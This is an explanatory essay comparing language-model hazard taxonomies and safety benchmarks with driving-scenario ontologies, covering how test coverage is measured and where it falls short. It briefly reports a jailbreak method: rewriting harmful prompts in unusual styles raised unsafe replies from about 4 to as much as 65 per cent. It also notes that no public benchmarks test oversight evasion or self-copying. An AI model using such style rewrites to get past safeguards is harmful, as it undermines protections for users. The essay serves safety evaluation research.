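# Hazard Taxonomies for Language-Model Safety Testing Compared with Driving Scenario Ontologies

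## How test lists are made and used for cars and for language models

A hazard taxonomy is a published list of the categories of hazard or harm that developers test a language model for, such as privacy, hate and self-harm. The categories are often arranged in levels. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers of automated vehicles also test against lists, but theirs contain road layouts, weather, objects and manoeuvres, which engineers combine into traffic situations to test the vehicle in. Both fields adopted lists because nobody can test everything that might happen on a road or in a conversation, so testers divide the possibilities into classes and sample each class. A danger that falls outside the classes, or in a part of a class that nobody sampled, can go undetected until it hurts someone.

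Makers of driver-assistance systems prove safety by driving many test kilometres, but *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) rejects this method as too expensive for cars that take over more of the driving. Serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to travel very far without one before the record is good evidence of safety. Engineers call this problem the "approval trap". *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) cites it as the reason to select safety-relevant situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur.

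Testers cannot try every possible conversation either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word messages, most of them nonsense, and users can write longer ones. Testers also cannot predict what a model will do by reading its program. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a safety benchmark for chatbots, treats generative AI as a black box. Testers therefore have to rely on a sample of possible conversations.

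### Hazard, harm and red teaming

Everyday speech runs hazard and harm together. Engineers keep them apart. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, and harm is the injury or loss that people, property or society suffer. A chatbot's reply that contains a workable script for a scam is a hazard; the victim's lost savings are the harm. The distinction is an old one in safety engineering, and Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, took their version of it from an international engineering standard. (MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks.)

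Risk combines how probable an event is with how bad its consequences would be. Ghosh and colleagues say that their taxonomy classifies hazardous content and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. A good score therefore means that a model seldom produced listed content in the test, but it doesn't measure how many people would have come to harm.

Red teaming means deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a model behave harmfully, so that developers can find and fix the failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a similar working definition, structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, and adds that the field has no consensus on its scope. Red teamers can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed set of test questions cannot do, but they often start from a list as well. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) includes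 a script that uses a risk area, its definition and sometimes an example to write a request for revised tester instructions. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners described going beyond such categories and drawing on what they knew of a system's defences and users, though developers and clients often influenced the plan and narrowed it.

### What a driving list contains

In automated-vehicle testing, a scenario is a description of how a traffic situation develops over time, used as a test case. A scene is a single snapshot from a scenario. A scenario ontology is a structured list of the elements that make up scenarios, such as road layout, weather, objects and manoeuvres, and the relations between them.

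The best-known way to sort those elements is the six-layer model, which grew out of the German research project PEGASUS. In the version by Scholtes and colleagues, layer 1 is the road itself, with its markings, signs and traffic lights. Layer 2 is roadside structures such as buildings, guardrails and trees. Layer 3 is temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks. Layer 4 is objects that move or could move, including parked cars. Layer 5 is the environment (weather, light, ice on the road), and layer 6 is digital information, such as messages between vehicles or the current state of a traffic light. Sorting takes some care because the same object can change layers. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it falls and layer 3 once it lies across the road.

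Scholtes and colleagues describe the six layers as a flat, informal taxonomy. An ontology also records relations, such as "drives behind", in a form a computer can process. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) builds one on the six layers.

Such a list describes roads in general, and no vehicle has to cope with everything on it. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of a system that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, and at speeds up to 60 km/h. Each condition pairs an attribute with a permitted value. The ODD covers the part of the world where all the conditions hold, and the car's makers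 are responsible for how it performs there.

Engineers also sort scenarios by what they know about them. The relevant standard, ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces these hazards to incomplete requirements and technical limits of the system, which cause harm only in particular circumstances. For example, a low sun might blind a working camera.

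SOTIF places every scenario in one of four areas: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, or unknown and safe. Testing and analysis turn unknown scenarios into known ones, and redesign turns known unsafe scenarios into safe ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the set of unknown and hazardous scenarios as small as possible. Diagrams of the four areas can mislead because each area's size represents its number of scenarios rather than their risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), citing the standard, notes that one common scenario with deadly results may carry more risk than a thousand rare ones.

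### From a row of the list to a simulated test

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists 21 things that an automated vehicle must be able to do and combines them with the six layers to produce tests. One entry, "lane change", belongs to motorway driving and involves both speed and steering.

Turning that row into something a simulator can run takes several steps, which Menzel and colleagues named. The engineer begins with a functional scenario, a description in words. In this case, the car is in the left lane of a motorway on a rainy night and finds an obstacle ahead. It needs to move into the centre lane just as another vehicle cuts in there.

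The next step is the logical scenario, which replaces every word with quantities and their ranges. "Motorway" becomes a number of lanes and a range of lane widths, and "rain" becomes a range of values for tyre grip. Relations become conditions on the numbers. For example, "the car follows the truck" becomes a requirement that the truck's position along the lane be greater than the car's. The engineer can also attach probabilities to the ranges if somebody has measured how often each value occurs on real roads.

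A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity. In Shinde and colleagues' example, the road has three lanes, each 3.6 metres wide, and the friction coefficient is 0.6. The vehicle that cuts in starts 1.5 seconds from collision.

The simulator can already run this scenario, but a test case also needs pass and fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. For the lane change, the car passes if it keeps more than a minimum time to collision in the new lane, stays within a limit on sideways acceleration, and settles near the middle of the lane within three seconds of finishing the manoeuvre. Shinde and colleagues raise the minimum time to collision by 20 per cent because of the rain and the dark, a figure they offer only as an illustration.

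If each of the six layers had only ten settings, there would be a million combinations, and pairing each with the 21 behaviours would give 21 million tests. Real quantities vary continuously, so the number of possible tests is unlimited. Engineers therefore pick representative values and values at the edges of the ranges. Menzel and colleagues note that an established procedure for choosing these values generates test cases systematically but provides no way to determine how much coverage is meaningful.

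### From a hazard category to a verdict

The process for chatbots begins with a category and a rule. The benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues has a category called "specialized advice", which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions. Under its rule, a reply may give such advice only with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional.

Outside suppliers then write 1,000 prompts per category for the official test set and another 1,000 per category for a practice set. They write as two imagined kinds of user. Naive users ask directly, while knowledgeable users add a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. An even split gives each kind of user about 500 prompts per category. Neither kind represents an expert who adapts each attack to the model's last reply.

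Suppose a prompt asks whether to put all your retirement savings into a single company's shares. The software sends the prompt to the chatbot, then passes the prompt and reply to a panel of language models, which classifies the reply as violating or nonviolating. People check a small fraction of these judgements. A reply violates the rule if it gives advice without a disclaimer, regardless of whether the advice is good. "Yes, go ahead" would therefore be a violation, while "Yes, go ahead, but talk to a financial adviser first" would pass, as would a refusal. The verdicts then contribute to a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

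A driving list names circumstances, and separate criteria such as distance and acceleration determine whether the car passes. If the simulated car hits something that no one thought to list, the simulator still registers a collision. A hazard taxonomy names the bad results, so testers use it both to write prompts and to judge replies. Ghosh and colleagues instruct human annotators to judge replies strictly by the written policy, whatever their own views. A reply that is harmful in a way the policy does not mention therefore counts as a pass. Driving tests can also miss failures, since a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything fails only if someone wrote a criterion for it, but chatbot tests are more exposed to this problem.

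A test list depends heavily on where its categories come from. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for model developers, finds that people often create harm taxonomies to group existing benchmarks, which have little basis in observation of real users. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes a similar tendency in red teaming to focus on risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have already caused public controversy.

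### Three ways a list can fail

A missing category is a kind of hazard or condition that the list does not name. In driving, this often happens because something new has appeared on the road. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, note that new objects appear constantly and make object detection less reliable. For example, a list of road users written before electric kick scooters existed has no row for a person who stands like a pedestrian and moves like a cyclist, so it yields no test with one. A list for chatbots might omit the hazard of a user relying on the chatbot for company and drifting away from friends. None of the twelve hazard definitions in Ghosh and colleagues mentions this, so no prompt tests for it and a reply that encourages it would not count as a violation.

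Some lists include a residual ("other") category for whatever fits no named one. The six-layer model has something close to this, since its examples for layer 4 end with "miscellaneous objects" such as balls and drink cans. Such a category gives a scooter a place once somebody has noticed it, but doesn't help an engineer think of scooters in the first place.

A missing combination is a set of listed elements that nobody has tested together. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a winter scene with a low sun over the road, an oncoming car in the other lane and a pedestrian crossing from left to right. Every element fits into the six layers. But a developer could test glare on an empty road, and pedestrians in good light, without ever testing the case in which the camera fails to detect the pedestrian against the sun. The chatbot equivalent is a listed hazard in a long conversation. The benchmark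 of Ghosh and colleagues has a category for self-harm, but each test consists of one prompt and one reply, and they acknowledge that it does not address hazards that emerge over extended dialogue. Adding rows to the list would not help in either case, because testers would still have to choose among far more combinations than they can run.

An untested category is a hazard that some published list names but that the developer's tests did not cover. A developer who consults only one list can have this kind of gap without knowing it, because another list may include hazards that the first omits. This is the easiest of the gaps to close, since the hazard has already been named and only the tests need to be written. In driving, Shinde and colleagues name five behaviours for hubs, the yards and depots where vehicles queue and dock, and report almost no published benchmarks for them. They note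 that companies may run unpublished tests. For chatbots, Vidgen and colleagues defined 13 hazard categories in the earlier MLCommons benchmark, but its 43,090 prompts covered only seven. By version 1.0 the list had changed to 12 categories, all of which had prompts.

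## The published lists side by side

The main hazard taxonomies for language models range from four entries to more than 1,700, mostly because they serve different purposes. One team wanted to map everything that researchers worry about, while another wanted a grade that a company buying a chatbot could read at a glance. A list of the second kind may omit hazards deliberately.

### Lists of hazards

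*Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021) was one of the first broad taxonomies for language models. It lists 21 risks in six areas, which range from discrimination and leaked private information to malicious use and environmental damage. One area covers harm from talking to a machine that sounds human, including misplaced trust and manipulation. The paper draws on research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, and is meant to give developers a structured view of the field rather than a set of test questions. It concentrates on the use of finished models and leaves aside most harms from training them, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. The 2022 version, *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models*, separates risks already observed in such models from those that were only expected.

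The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons has a narrower purpose. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson, one of the benchmark's chairs, calls its subject "product safety", meaning near-term hazards that users of AI systems cause or suffer. By design, the benchmark does not cover models that become too autonomous or that damage the economy or the environment.

An MLCommons working group chose the categories by consensus. Anyone could join, though most members were researchers and engineers. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a list simple enough for companies and regulators in many countries to adopt as a minimum, and they expect some providers to be stricter. They also report that the guidelines follow US cultural norms and that the group did not hold a public comment period, which is common when writing global policies.

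The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* explains that version 0.5 concentrated on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions. This focus makes agreement easier but some omissions likely, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely user to give up on friends, which is legal in most places. The list shrank from 13 categories to 12 in version 1.0 because elections, previously a separate category, became part of specialized advice.

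Five of the twelve are physical hazards, which could injure someone directly: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. Ghosh and colleagues call the remaining two, sexual content and specialized advice, contextual. Testers may switch these two off, because erotic writing, for example, may be the purpose of one product but unacceptable in a chatbot for children. MLCommons itself left out specialized advice in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which uses the other 11 categories to measure how well models withstand prompts built to defeat their safeguards.

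Someone who reads only the names of the twelve categories could also easily think that the test covers more than it does. The "hate" category covers replies that demean people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not for their profession or political affiliation. The "suicide and self-harm" category allows replies that encourage smoking or extreme sports, because people who do these things do not want to be hurt. Most of the crime categories allow a reply to describe a crime and forbid it only to enable, encourage or endorse one. These limits are reasonable, since a stricter rule would fail a model for discussing history.

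Ghosh and colleagues also state what the list leaves out. They regard some hazards, such as environmental impact, as untestable, and they treat bias as out of scope. MLCommons says on its website that the test is too short for bias, which is among the hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. A pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe suggests a slightly different reason. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, one matching a stereotype such as "ballet is for girls" and one reversing it, and compare how positive the replies are. These conversations can be short, but neither reply need be a violation by itself, and a benchmark that judges one reply at a time cannot record a difference between two.

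MLCommons has kept the same twelve categories since version 1.0. Its assessment standard had reached version 1.4 by October 2026, and the main change was that annotators now score each reply separately for "legitimization" and "enablement". A second document sets out which scores count as violations, so MLCommons can change which replies fail without rewriting the definitions.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) introduced AIR 2024, a much finer list made to compare what governments and companies restrict. It draws on 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sorts the risks named there into a tree with four levels. The top level has four branches: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. The bottom level has 314 categories. A companion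 benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, tests models on these categories with 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. Every category is based on a risk that some government or company had already written down, so the list leaves out any hazard that none of the 24 policies mentioned.

The MIT AI Risk Repository compiles risks from existing lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) took 777 risks from 43 frameworks, and by the end of 2025 their updates had brought the total to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. Many entries overlap, so the total overstates the number of distinct risks. The repository sorts the entries into seven domains with 24 subdomains. It also sorts them by cause, according to whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Researchers, auditors and policymakers can use the repository as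 a reference, but it contains no test prompts. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues warn that it may miss emerging risks and risks specific to one field. A single reviewer extracted and coded the entries, which leaves room for error.

The list in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the shortest and has the most legal weight. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and names four systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect society on a large scale. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down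 a model.

A company that signs the Code must always assess these four risks, and it must also search for others. It starts from broad types of harm, such as harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights, and lists the risks of those types that its model might create. It has to consider what the model can do, how people will use it, and what is known from similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It then decides which of these risks are systemic and assesses those as well. This requires more of the company than a residual category does, though much still depends on how thoroughly the company searches.

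Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, found no existing taxonomy suitable for testing the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They rejected some lists for having more than 50 categories and others for leaving too much out. Some were uneven, with several categories for cyber attacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment. They made their own list of 11 categories, taking three from the EU Code and deriving the rest from a review of established taxonomies.

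Uneven division into categories matters because it affects how much each subject counts toward the total score. Waibl and colleagues use 100 harmful prompts for each category in their test of input filters, and AILuminate's official set has 1,000 for each, so a subject split into more categories counts for more. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes include fraud, arson, drug crime, illegal gun-making and hacking, and prompts about all of these together make up one twelfth of the overall grade. Defamation alone makes up another twelfth, so it has as much weight as all those crimes combined, even if nobody believes it is as dangerous.

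### Lists for driving

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) offers engineers a checklist for deciding what a self-driving car must handle. Its operating conditions include familiar ones, such as slopes, ice and glare, and ones that are easier to forget, such as electromagnetic interference, local customs for negotiating who goes first, and how fresh the map data are. The paper also covers objects and events, manoeuvres, and faults in the vehicle. Under the checklist, designers should state which rare elements, such as toll booths and police traffic stops, are within scope. The lists have no fixed number of categories, and Koopman and Fratrik present them as a starting point rather than a complete account.

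ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives the industry a shared vocabulary for describing operational design domains, the conditions in which a driving system may operate. It builds on an earlier British specification and sorts these conditions into three main groups: scenery (roads, junctions and structures such as bridges), environmental conditions (weather, light and airborne particles) and dynamic elements (traffic). With common terms, a manufacturer, a test laboratory and a regulator can all mean the same thing by "heavy rain". The standard doesn't specify what a car must be able to do in the conditions it describes, which Shinde and colleagues point out is true of such specifications in general.

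Their own list of 21 driving competencies is an attempt to fill that gap. They start from the six-layer model and identify which layers dominate in each setting. On motorways these are lane geometry, signs, other vehicles and high speed. In towns, pedestrians and cyclists join the traffic, and road users negotiate who goes first. In depots and yards, site rules and digitally assigned parking bays matter most. The list has eight competencies for motorways, eight for towns and five for depots.

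Each entry follows the same template. For an unprotected left turn, where the car has no signal phase of its own, the trigger is a route that requires the turn. The entry conditions are a permissive light, an acceptable gap in oncoming traffic and no pedestrian in the way. The other fields specify when the turn is over, what the car must detect, which measurements apply, and how the requirements change with the conditions, such as a larger gap in poor visibility.

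Shinde and colleagues at Torc Robotics call the taxonomy illustrative, not comprehensive. They treat each behaviour separately and do not specify the transitions between behaviours, such as leaving a motorway for a town street. They also know of no published way to measure how much of such a list a set of tests covers.

| List | Purpose | Size | Where the entries came from | What an entry usually names |
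|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021–22) | Structure the field of risks | 21 risks in 6 areas | Research literature and expert judgement | A harm or its source |
| AILuminate v0.5 | Trial version of a chatbot benchmark | 13 categories, 7 tested | MLCommons working group | A kind of harmful reply |
| AILuminate v1.0 (Ghosh and colleagues) | Grade general-purpose chatbots | 12 categories, unchanged in October 2026 | Consensus in the working group | A kind of harmful reply |
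| AIR 2024 | Compare and test what policies restrict | 314 categories in 4 levels | 24 government and company policies | A restricted use or output |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Reference database | Over 1,700 risks, 24 subdomains | 74 earlier frameworks | A risk as others described it |
| EU Code of Practice | Compliance for the most capable models | 4 risks, plus any the provider identifies | Expert drafting with consultation | A large-scale danger |
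| Waibl and colleagues | Test input and output filters | 11 categories | EU Code and earlier taxonomies | The topic of a request or reply |
| Koopman and Fratrik (2019) | Checklist for designers | No fixed number | Engineering knowledge | A condition, object, event or fault |
| ISO 34503 (2023) | Shared terms for operating conditions | 3 main groups | Standards committee | An operating condition |
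| Shinde and colleagues | Specify what a vehicle must do | 21 competencies in 3 settings | Six-layer model and industry standards | A driving behaviour |

### What a row stands for

The sizes in the table cannot be compared directly because the lists define their categories differently. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot for a program to break into the company's payroll system and gets one that works. AILuminate would class the reply under nonviolent crimes, whose definition gives hacking as an example. The reply also fits the "Cyber" category in Waibl and colleagues' list. The EU Code would count it as cyber offence only if the program could help with large-scale attacks. A break-in at one firm probably isn't large enough, so the exchange may not fit any of the Code's four categories.

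These labels differ, but they all describe either the subject of the conversation or the damage it could do. None records that the user worked for the victim, wrote in English and asked only once, or that the chatbot could not run the program itself.

Driving lists, by contrast, classify each element of a road scene separately. For example, a car is waiting in fog to turn left across oncoming traffic. The light is green, a van is approaching, and a pedestrian has just stepped onto the crossing on the road the car is turning into. ISO 34503 classifies the junction as scenery, the fog as an environmental condition, and the van and the pedestrian as dynamic elements. The six-layer model puts the road surface in layer 1, the van and the pedestrian in layer 4, and the fog in layer 5. Classification still takes some judgement. Scholtes and colleagues put traffic lights in layer 1, while Shinde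 and colleagues, citing the same model, put traffic signals in layer 2.

The scene therefore gets several labels at once, but a reader can't tell from them whether anything will go wrong. Drivers regularly get through junctions like this one in fog. Driving ontologies mostly list conditions the system meets, whereas hazard taxonomies mostly list topics or outcomes. There are exceptions on both sides. Shinde and colleagues list behaviours, and the MIT repository's sorting by cause records something about circumstances.

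Conditions are easy to combine. Fog can go with any junction and any van, and each combination is a new test. Combining outcomes is less useful, since few testers would learn much from prompts that invite defamation and self-harm together. AILuminate's software files every violation under the category of the prompt, even when the reply does harm in a different category. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a defamation prompt draws a reply that contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime, and the failure counts against the model's defamation grade.

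The closer counterpart of a scenario ontology is a hazard taxonomy crossed with the circumstances of the conversation: who is asking, in which language, for how long, and what tools the model can use. Shinde and colleagues write a family of driving tests as

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

where b is one of the 21 behaviours, ω is one choice of conditions from all six layers, and the symbol ⊗ means that the car performs the behaviour under those conditions. A family of chatbot tests could have the same form, with a hazard in place of b and the user, language, length and tools in ω.

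A flat list of hazards doesn't show which combinations of hazard and circumstances a test leaves out. A small grid might have three kinds of user (naive, knowledgeable and expert attacker), two languages (English and French), short or long conversations, and a model with or without tools. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 sets of circumstances and, with twelve hazards, 288 cells. AILuminate's safety test has naive and knowledgeable users in both languages, but only single prompts and no tools, so it fills 4 of the 24 sets, or 48 cells, which is one sixth of the grid. On the flat list its coverage looks complete, because all twelve categories have prompts. The fraction itself means little, since a different choice of users or languages would change it and some cells matter far more than others.

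Circumstances such as the style of a prompt can change the result a great deal. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate prompts in unfamiliar styles, such as theological debate or bureaucratic prose, while keeping the harmful aim and the hazard label. They tested 31 models. The original prompts drew unsafe replies 3.84 per cent of the time, and the rewritten ones between 37 and 65 per cent, depending on the style. The judges were language models instructed to call uncertain cases unsafe, which may have raised the figures somewhat. Because the category was the same in each comparison, a score for the category alone would have predicted very little. Style would add another dimension to the grid, with no obvious limit to the number of styles needed.

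People who test agents, models that can act through tools, have moved further in this direction. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) rejects a flat set of labels as too limited to describe what goes wrong when an agent works through many steps. It gives each unsafe run three labels, for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. For the payroll example, these might be a malicious user, a failure to refuse and a financial loss. For a new setting, it adds detailed categories under the same three headings so that results remain comparable across settings. This resembles how engineers fill in the six layers for a new kind of road.

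*Boiling the Frog* (2026) sorts the benchmarks themselves by whether they test a model or an agent, in one turn or many, and in a simulated environment or one where actions actually run. It notes that persuasion and deception often emerge only over a series of exchanges. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses one classification for ten kinds of risk and a separate one, with six dimensions, for how a benchmark measures them. It rates existing coverage as high for risks from several agents working together, moderate for direct misuse and very low for robustness and reliability. Separating the two classifications is useful because a risk can have plenty of benchmarks that all test it in much the same way, which a count of benchmarks per category would not show.

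### Matching the EU's risks to AILuminate's categories

The EU Code carries legal weight and AILuminate already has prompts, so a tester might use AILuminate to test for the risks in the Code. Galisai and colleagues published a table that assigns each AILuminate category to one of those risks. They split specialized advice into its four subjects, giving 15 categories instead of 12. The last column below is an assessment of their matches against AILuminate's own definitions.

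| Risk in the EU Code | AILuminate categories assigned to it | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Indiscriminate weapons | Closely, though AILuminate also includes high-yield explosives |
| Cyber offence | Intellectual property, privacy | Poorly, since AILuminate files hacking under nonviolent crimes |
| Harmful manipulation | The other 12, including violent crimes, hate and sexual content | Poorly, since no category is about a model manipulating people |
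| Loss of control | None | No counterpart |

The payroll program is plainly a cyber matter, but AILuminate files it under nonviolent crimes, which Galisai and colleagues assign to harmful manipulation. Their cyber offence category consists of prompts about copyright and personal data. Some of those may be requests for stolen passwords, which are related to hacking, but most of what the Code includes in cyber offence falls under other categories.

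Galisai and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 30.8 per cent of the prompts under harmful manipulation. That figure is in effect an average over twelve categories that include election advice and child sexual exploitation, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model manipulates anyone. The paper describes the Code as an inspiration, which is fair, but it also concludes that providers do not appear to address any of the Code's risks adequately. The evidence supports this conclusion much better for CBRN than for the other risks.

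The mapping goes wrong mainly because it starts from AILuminate's categories rather than the Code's risks. It has to fit every AILuminate category into the Code, which has no natural place for defamation or pornography. These harm individuals but rarely threaten society as a whole. Waibl and colleagues began with the Code's risks and gave cyber offence and harmful manipulation their own categories, so their taxonomy is the better guide to those two.

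Neither list has a row for loss of control. Waibl and colleagues consider it inapplicable to the filters they test. AILuminate examines single replies from models without tools, and such models have little opportunity to escape anyone's control. Each omission makes sense for the product being tested. But if every public benchmark makes a similar decision, none will test for a risk that the Code names.

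*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the model capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules. More than half of the relevant questions concerned hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI systems on its own, the abilities most closely tied to loss of control. The result applies to public question sets from 2025 and earlier. Large developers also run their own tests, including some on these abilities, and counting public questions does not measure the quality of those tests.

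## What logic and statistics say about completeness

Adding a category called "other" makes any list of hazards exhaustive, but it doesn't help with testing. A writer can produce a thousand prompts from the category "defamation" and its definition, but has nothing to work from when the category is "any hazard unlike these twelve".

A residual category becomes useful once there are real cases to put in it. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) uses one to sort the failures of language models that help analysts study cyber threats. People read a small subset of the failures and draft a list of types. A language model then labels each remaining failure with one of these types or "other". If new patterns emerge, people add them to the list and the labelling starts again, until a round produces no new types. The final list covers the failures in the collection,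 but it can't include a type that never occurred there. Developers can sort real conversations the same way and measure how many end up in the residual category.

A claim that a list is complete must specify a purpose and a level of detail. "Harm to people, property or society" covers every harm by definition, and three prompts would test each part of it. If every possible conversation were its own category, nobody could write the list. Useful lists lie somewhere in between, and finer ones are harder to complete. Rossberg (2026) describes this trade-off for software that sorts traffic into scenario categories. With more categories, the scenarios in each can be more alike, but each category occurs less often, so engineers need more data to see them all. Purpose matters as much as level of detail. MLCommons could correctly call its twelve categories complete for the product it wanted to grade,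 while an EU regulator could correctly object that they omit loss of control.

Harm also depends on norms, and norms change. For example, many people regard a chatbot playing an adult user's romantic partner as harmless entertainment. If opinion or the law turned against it, replies that passed last year's test would become violations, although neither the model nor its users had changed. A hazard taxonomy can therefore become incomplete without anything new happening in the conversations. Driving has norms as well, such as how closely a car may pass a cyclist, and engineers have to revise those criteria when the rules change. But what counts as a collision is the same in every country and every year, and a simulator can detect one from the positions of the two vehicles.

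### Counting the combinations

Twelve categories look easy to cover with thousands of prompts. AILuminate's official and practice sets hold 24,000 between them. Suppose the writers had divided these evenly among the 12 hazards and three kinds of user: the naive and knowledgeable users of the actual benchmark, plus an expert attacker. Each of the 36 cells would contain

24,000 / (12 × 3) ≈ 667 prompts.

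Now add two dimensions that are purely hypothetical, ten languages and five tool settings (for example no tools, web search, email, a program that runs code, and a payment account). There are then 12 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 1,800 cells, and each contains

24,000 / 1,800 ≈ 13 prompts.

Testers can use fewer prompts by covering every pair of settings at least once, such as Hindi with email or email with self-harm, instead of every full combination. For this grid, 120 well-chosen prompts would be enough. But such a test may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings coincide. One prompt per pair is also weak evidence about a system that can answer the same question differently each time.

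Some dangers don't fit into a grid because they depend on the order of events. Bogdoll and colleagues discuss grids that engineers build by listing the dimensions of an operational design domain and the possible values of each, which produces unusual combinations but not sequences. In one of their examples, a turning car briefly hides a pedestrian. A description of that moment alone would not include the pedestrian, and only someone who had seen the moments before it would know to expect one. Order also matters in long conversations. A user might ask about a relative's medication, then the relative's habits, then doses that would pass unnoticed, and a tester who sorted each message separately could miss where the questions were leading.

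Filling all 1,800 cells of the grid would give a tester no evidence about a hazard outside the twelve it lists, because the grid only combines entries that somebody has already thought of.

### Class coverage

The simplest measure of coverage divides the number of classes that appeared in a test by the number that could have appeared:

class coverage = classes observed / classes feasible.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) applies it to recorded driving. Its first example has three yes-or-no features: whether the car turns left, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian crosses. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, so a recording that shows only one of them has a coverage of 1/8, or 12.5 per cent.

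The main experiment consisted of 100 five-minute simulations on three town maps, with random weather and up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Treating each vehicle in turn as the one under test produced 1,104 hours of driving, which the researchers cut into 113,767 segments. They then measured coverage several times on the same data, counting different features each time.

| Features counted | Classes observed |
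|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs (layers 1 and 2) | 100% |
| Weather, daylight and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in various conditions | Over 90% |
| Other road users (layer 4) | 72% |
| Layers 1, 2 and 4 combined | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

A developer could thus report either 100 or 26 per cent for the same driving. The lower figure may be too low, because Schallau and colleagues count every class that their model permits, and some of those may be impossible on a real road. It may also be too high, because they left layers 3 and 6 out of the count, as their simulator had no roadworks or digital messages. The figure was therefore no lower for a car that had never encountered roadworks.

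Coverage is more useful for finding particular gaps. When all features were counted, 3,702 classes never appeared. That was too many to inspect, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. Several of these missing pairs involved overtaking, which occurred in only 0.25 per cent of the segments on multi-lane roads. Engineers who know this can simulate more overtaking. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, ask whether the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the vehicle's operational design domain.

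Red teamers use class coverage too. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that generates and refines attacks. Its coverage score is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the software found a successful attack. Six successful attacks, one in each category, therefore give a full score. The developers also measure how much each attack differs from known ones, which is sensible because the coverage score can't rise after the sixth category, however many new attacks the software finds.

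### How long to look for something rare

Class coverage leaves out how often each class occurs. A tester who can draw random samples may want to know how many it takes to see a rare kind of event at least once. Let p be the probability that any one sample shows it. The chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5 per cent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. A hazard that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random conversations to find with 95 per cent probability. One that occurs in a million takes three million, yet a service with a billion conversations a month would produce about a thousand cases of it every month.

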